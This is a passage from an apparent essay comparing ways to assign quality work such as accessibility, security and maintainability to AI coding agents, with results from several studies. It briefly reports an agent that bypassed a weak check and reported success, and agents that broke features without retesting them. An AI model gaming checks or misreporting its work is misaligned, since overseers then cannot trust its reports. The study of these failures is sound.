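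The law works around Herley's asymmetry. Regulators don't need proof that a product is secure, because the manufacturer has to repair newly discovered holes. If a mathematical advance weakens the encryption in a smart lock, the manufacturer has to repair it even if the lock passed a test in the factory. The duty also makes maintainability more valuable, since a company that has to repair a product for five years spends more if the code is hard to change.

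It is too early to know whether the law will make products safer. A manufacturer could follow the process and still fix the wrong things, and "without delay" leaves room for argument. The end of the support period is also only a legal endpoint, because attackers may keep finding holes for as long as people use the product.

### Three designs for giving this work to AI systems

A project that uses coding agents can include a non-functional requirement in the original task, assign it to a separate reviewer, or return to it on a schedule.

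| Design | When the work ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold inside the task | The result meets a stated limit | The agent can meet the limit without achieving the quality |
| Separate review task | The reviewer reports, and someone decides what to fix | The reviewer may share the builder's blind spots |
| Recurring task with a budget | Each round ends at the limit or when the budget runs out | The cost continues, and its benefit is largely untested |

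Huq and colleagues' study has the clearest evidence on thresholds for usability. They repeated 24 of their website runs with a Skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load when it fits the task. One Skill explained how to audit accessibility in general, and the other contained scripts that measure contrast. The researchers edited both so that agents would use them after building the site.

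| Average result | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional score | 97.4 | 78.4 | 94.3 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Both Skills improved accessibility, but no site became free of violations. Function fell 19 points with the general Skill, although agents used 53 per cent more tokens. Some agents may have broken features while repairing accessibility and not retested them. Function fell only about three points with the contrast Skill, so a large loss isn't inevitable. A script that returns a number led more agents to check their work than written advice did.

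The three blind testers noticed less improvement than the tools measured. They reported 38 problems on the original versions and 32 on those built with the general Skill. Chance or practice could explain that difference, because there were only three testers and they did the same tasks on both versions.

Some repairs satisfied one rule by breaking another. Agents gave buttons longer hidden names for screen readers, but those names left out the words visible on the screen. When someone who controls a computer by voice says the visible words, the browser can't find the button.

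Security thresholds have similar side effects. The requirements Farinha delivered led to stricter servers that failed functional tests. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, the paragraph of requirements named mechanisms such as password hashing and secure login sessions, and agents often added login code to applications that had no users. Serious findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but the applications declared roughly twice as many outside libraries, and those libraries had more published warnings about serious flaws.

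Even with a mathematical proof, someone still has to choose the right threshold. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents wrote security software and a theorem prover checked it against a specification. This ruled out whole classes of defect, such as memory errors. But one encoder was correct for only one of its settings, and a routine for producing encryption keys passed every proof with its parts in the wrong order. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

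A separate review makes checking the quality its own task, done by a reviewer who isn't rewarded for adding features. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended a similar division of work. METR's maintainers caught many problems that tests had missed, but expert time is expensive. AI reviewers are cheaper but less dependable. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models found accessibility problems that automated checkers can't detect, though not consistently.

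Independent review is hard to arrange when AI systems both build and review the software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) acknowledges that its reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that built the software, so they may have overlooked the same things. *ESAA-Security* (2026) organises an agent's security audit around OWASP's categories and keeps a log that others can replay. The log helps people judge the audit by showing what the agent examined, but it can't reveal a hole the agent failed to recognise. A reviewer also needs the power to get problems fixed, as the safety lead had in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments.

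The third design treats each round of work as a bounded task, although the rounds have no planned end. The shop could give an agent two hours every Monday to time the order page under load, check for new warnings about its libraries and fix any problems it finds. This suits qualities that can get worse even when the code doesn't change. For example, somebody may discover a flaw next year in one of the libraries that agents installed in response to a security prompt.

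Qualities can also decline gradually. *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors WebAIM detected per home page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, then rose to 56.1 in 2026. Qwen Code's growing token use is another example. Regularly running even a small set of tasks might have revealed that growth, with a fraction of the work of testing every release.

There is little direct evidence that recurring AI work improves these qualities. The review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) finds that most systems handle narrow jobs, such as writing image descriptions, and that researchers have done little on continuous monitoring. Error budgets are a working precedent, but human engineers decide how to spend them. An agent told to improve maintainability every week might keep rearranging code that was already good enough, so it needs permission to change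 nothing. For security, two hours without a finding would justify ending that Monday's round, but not cancelling the next one.
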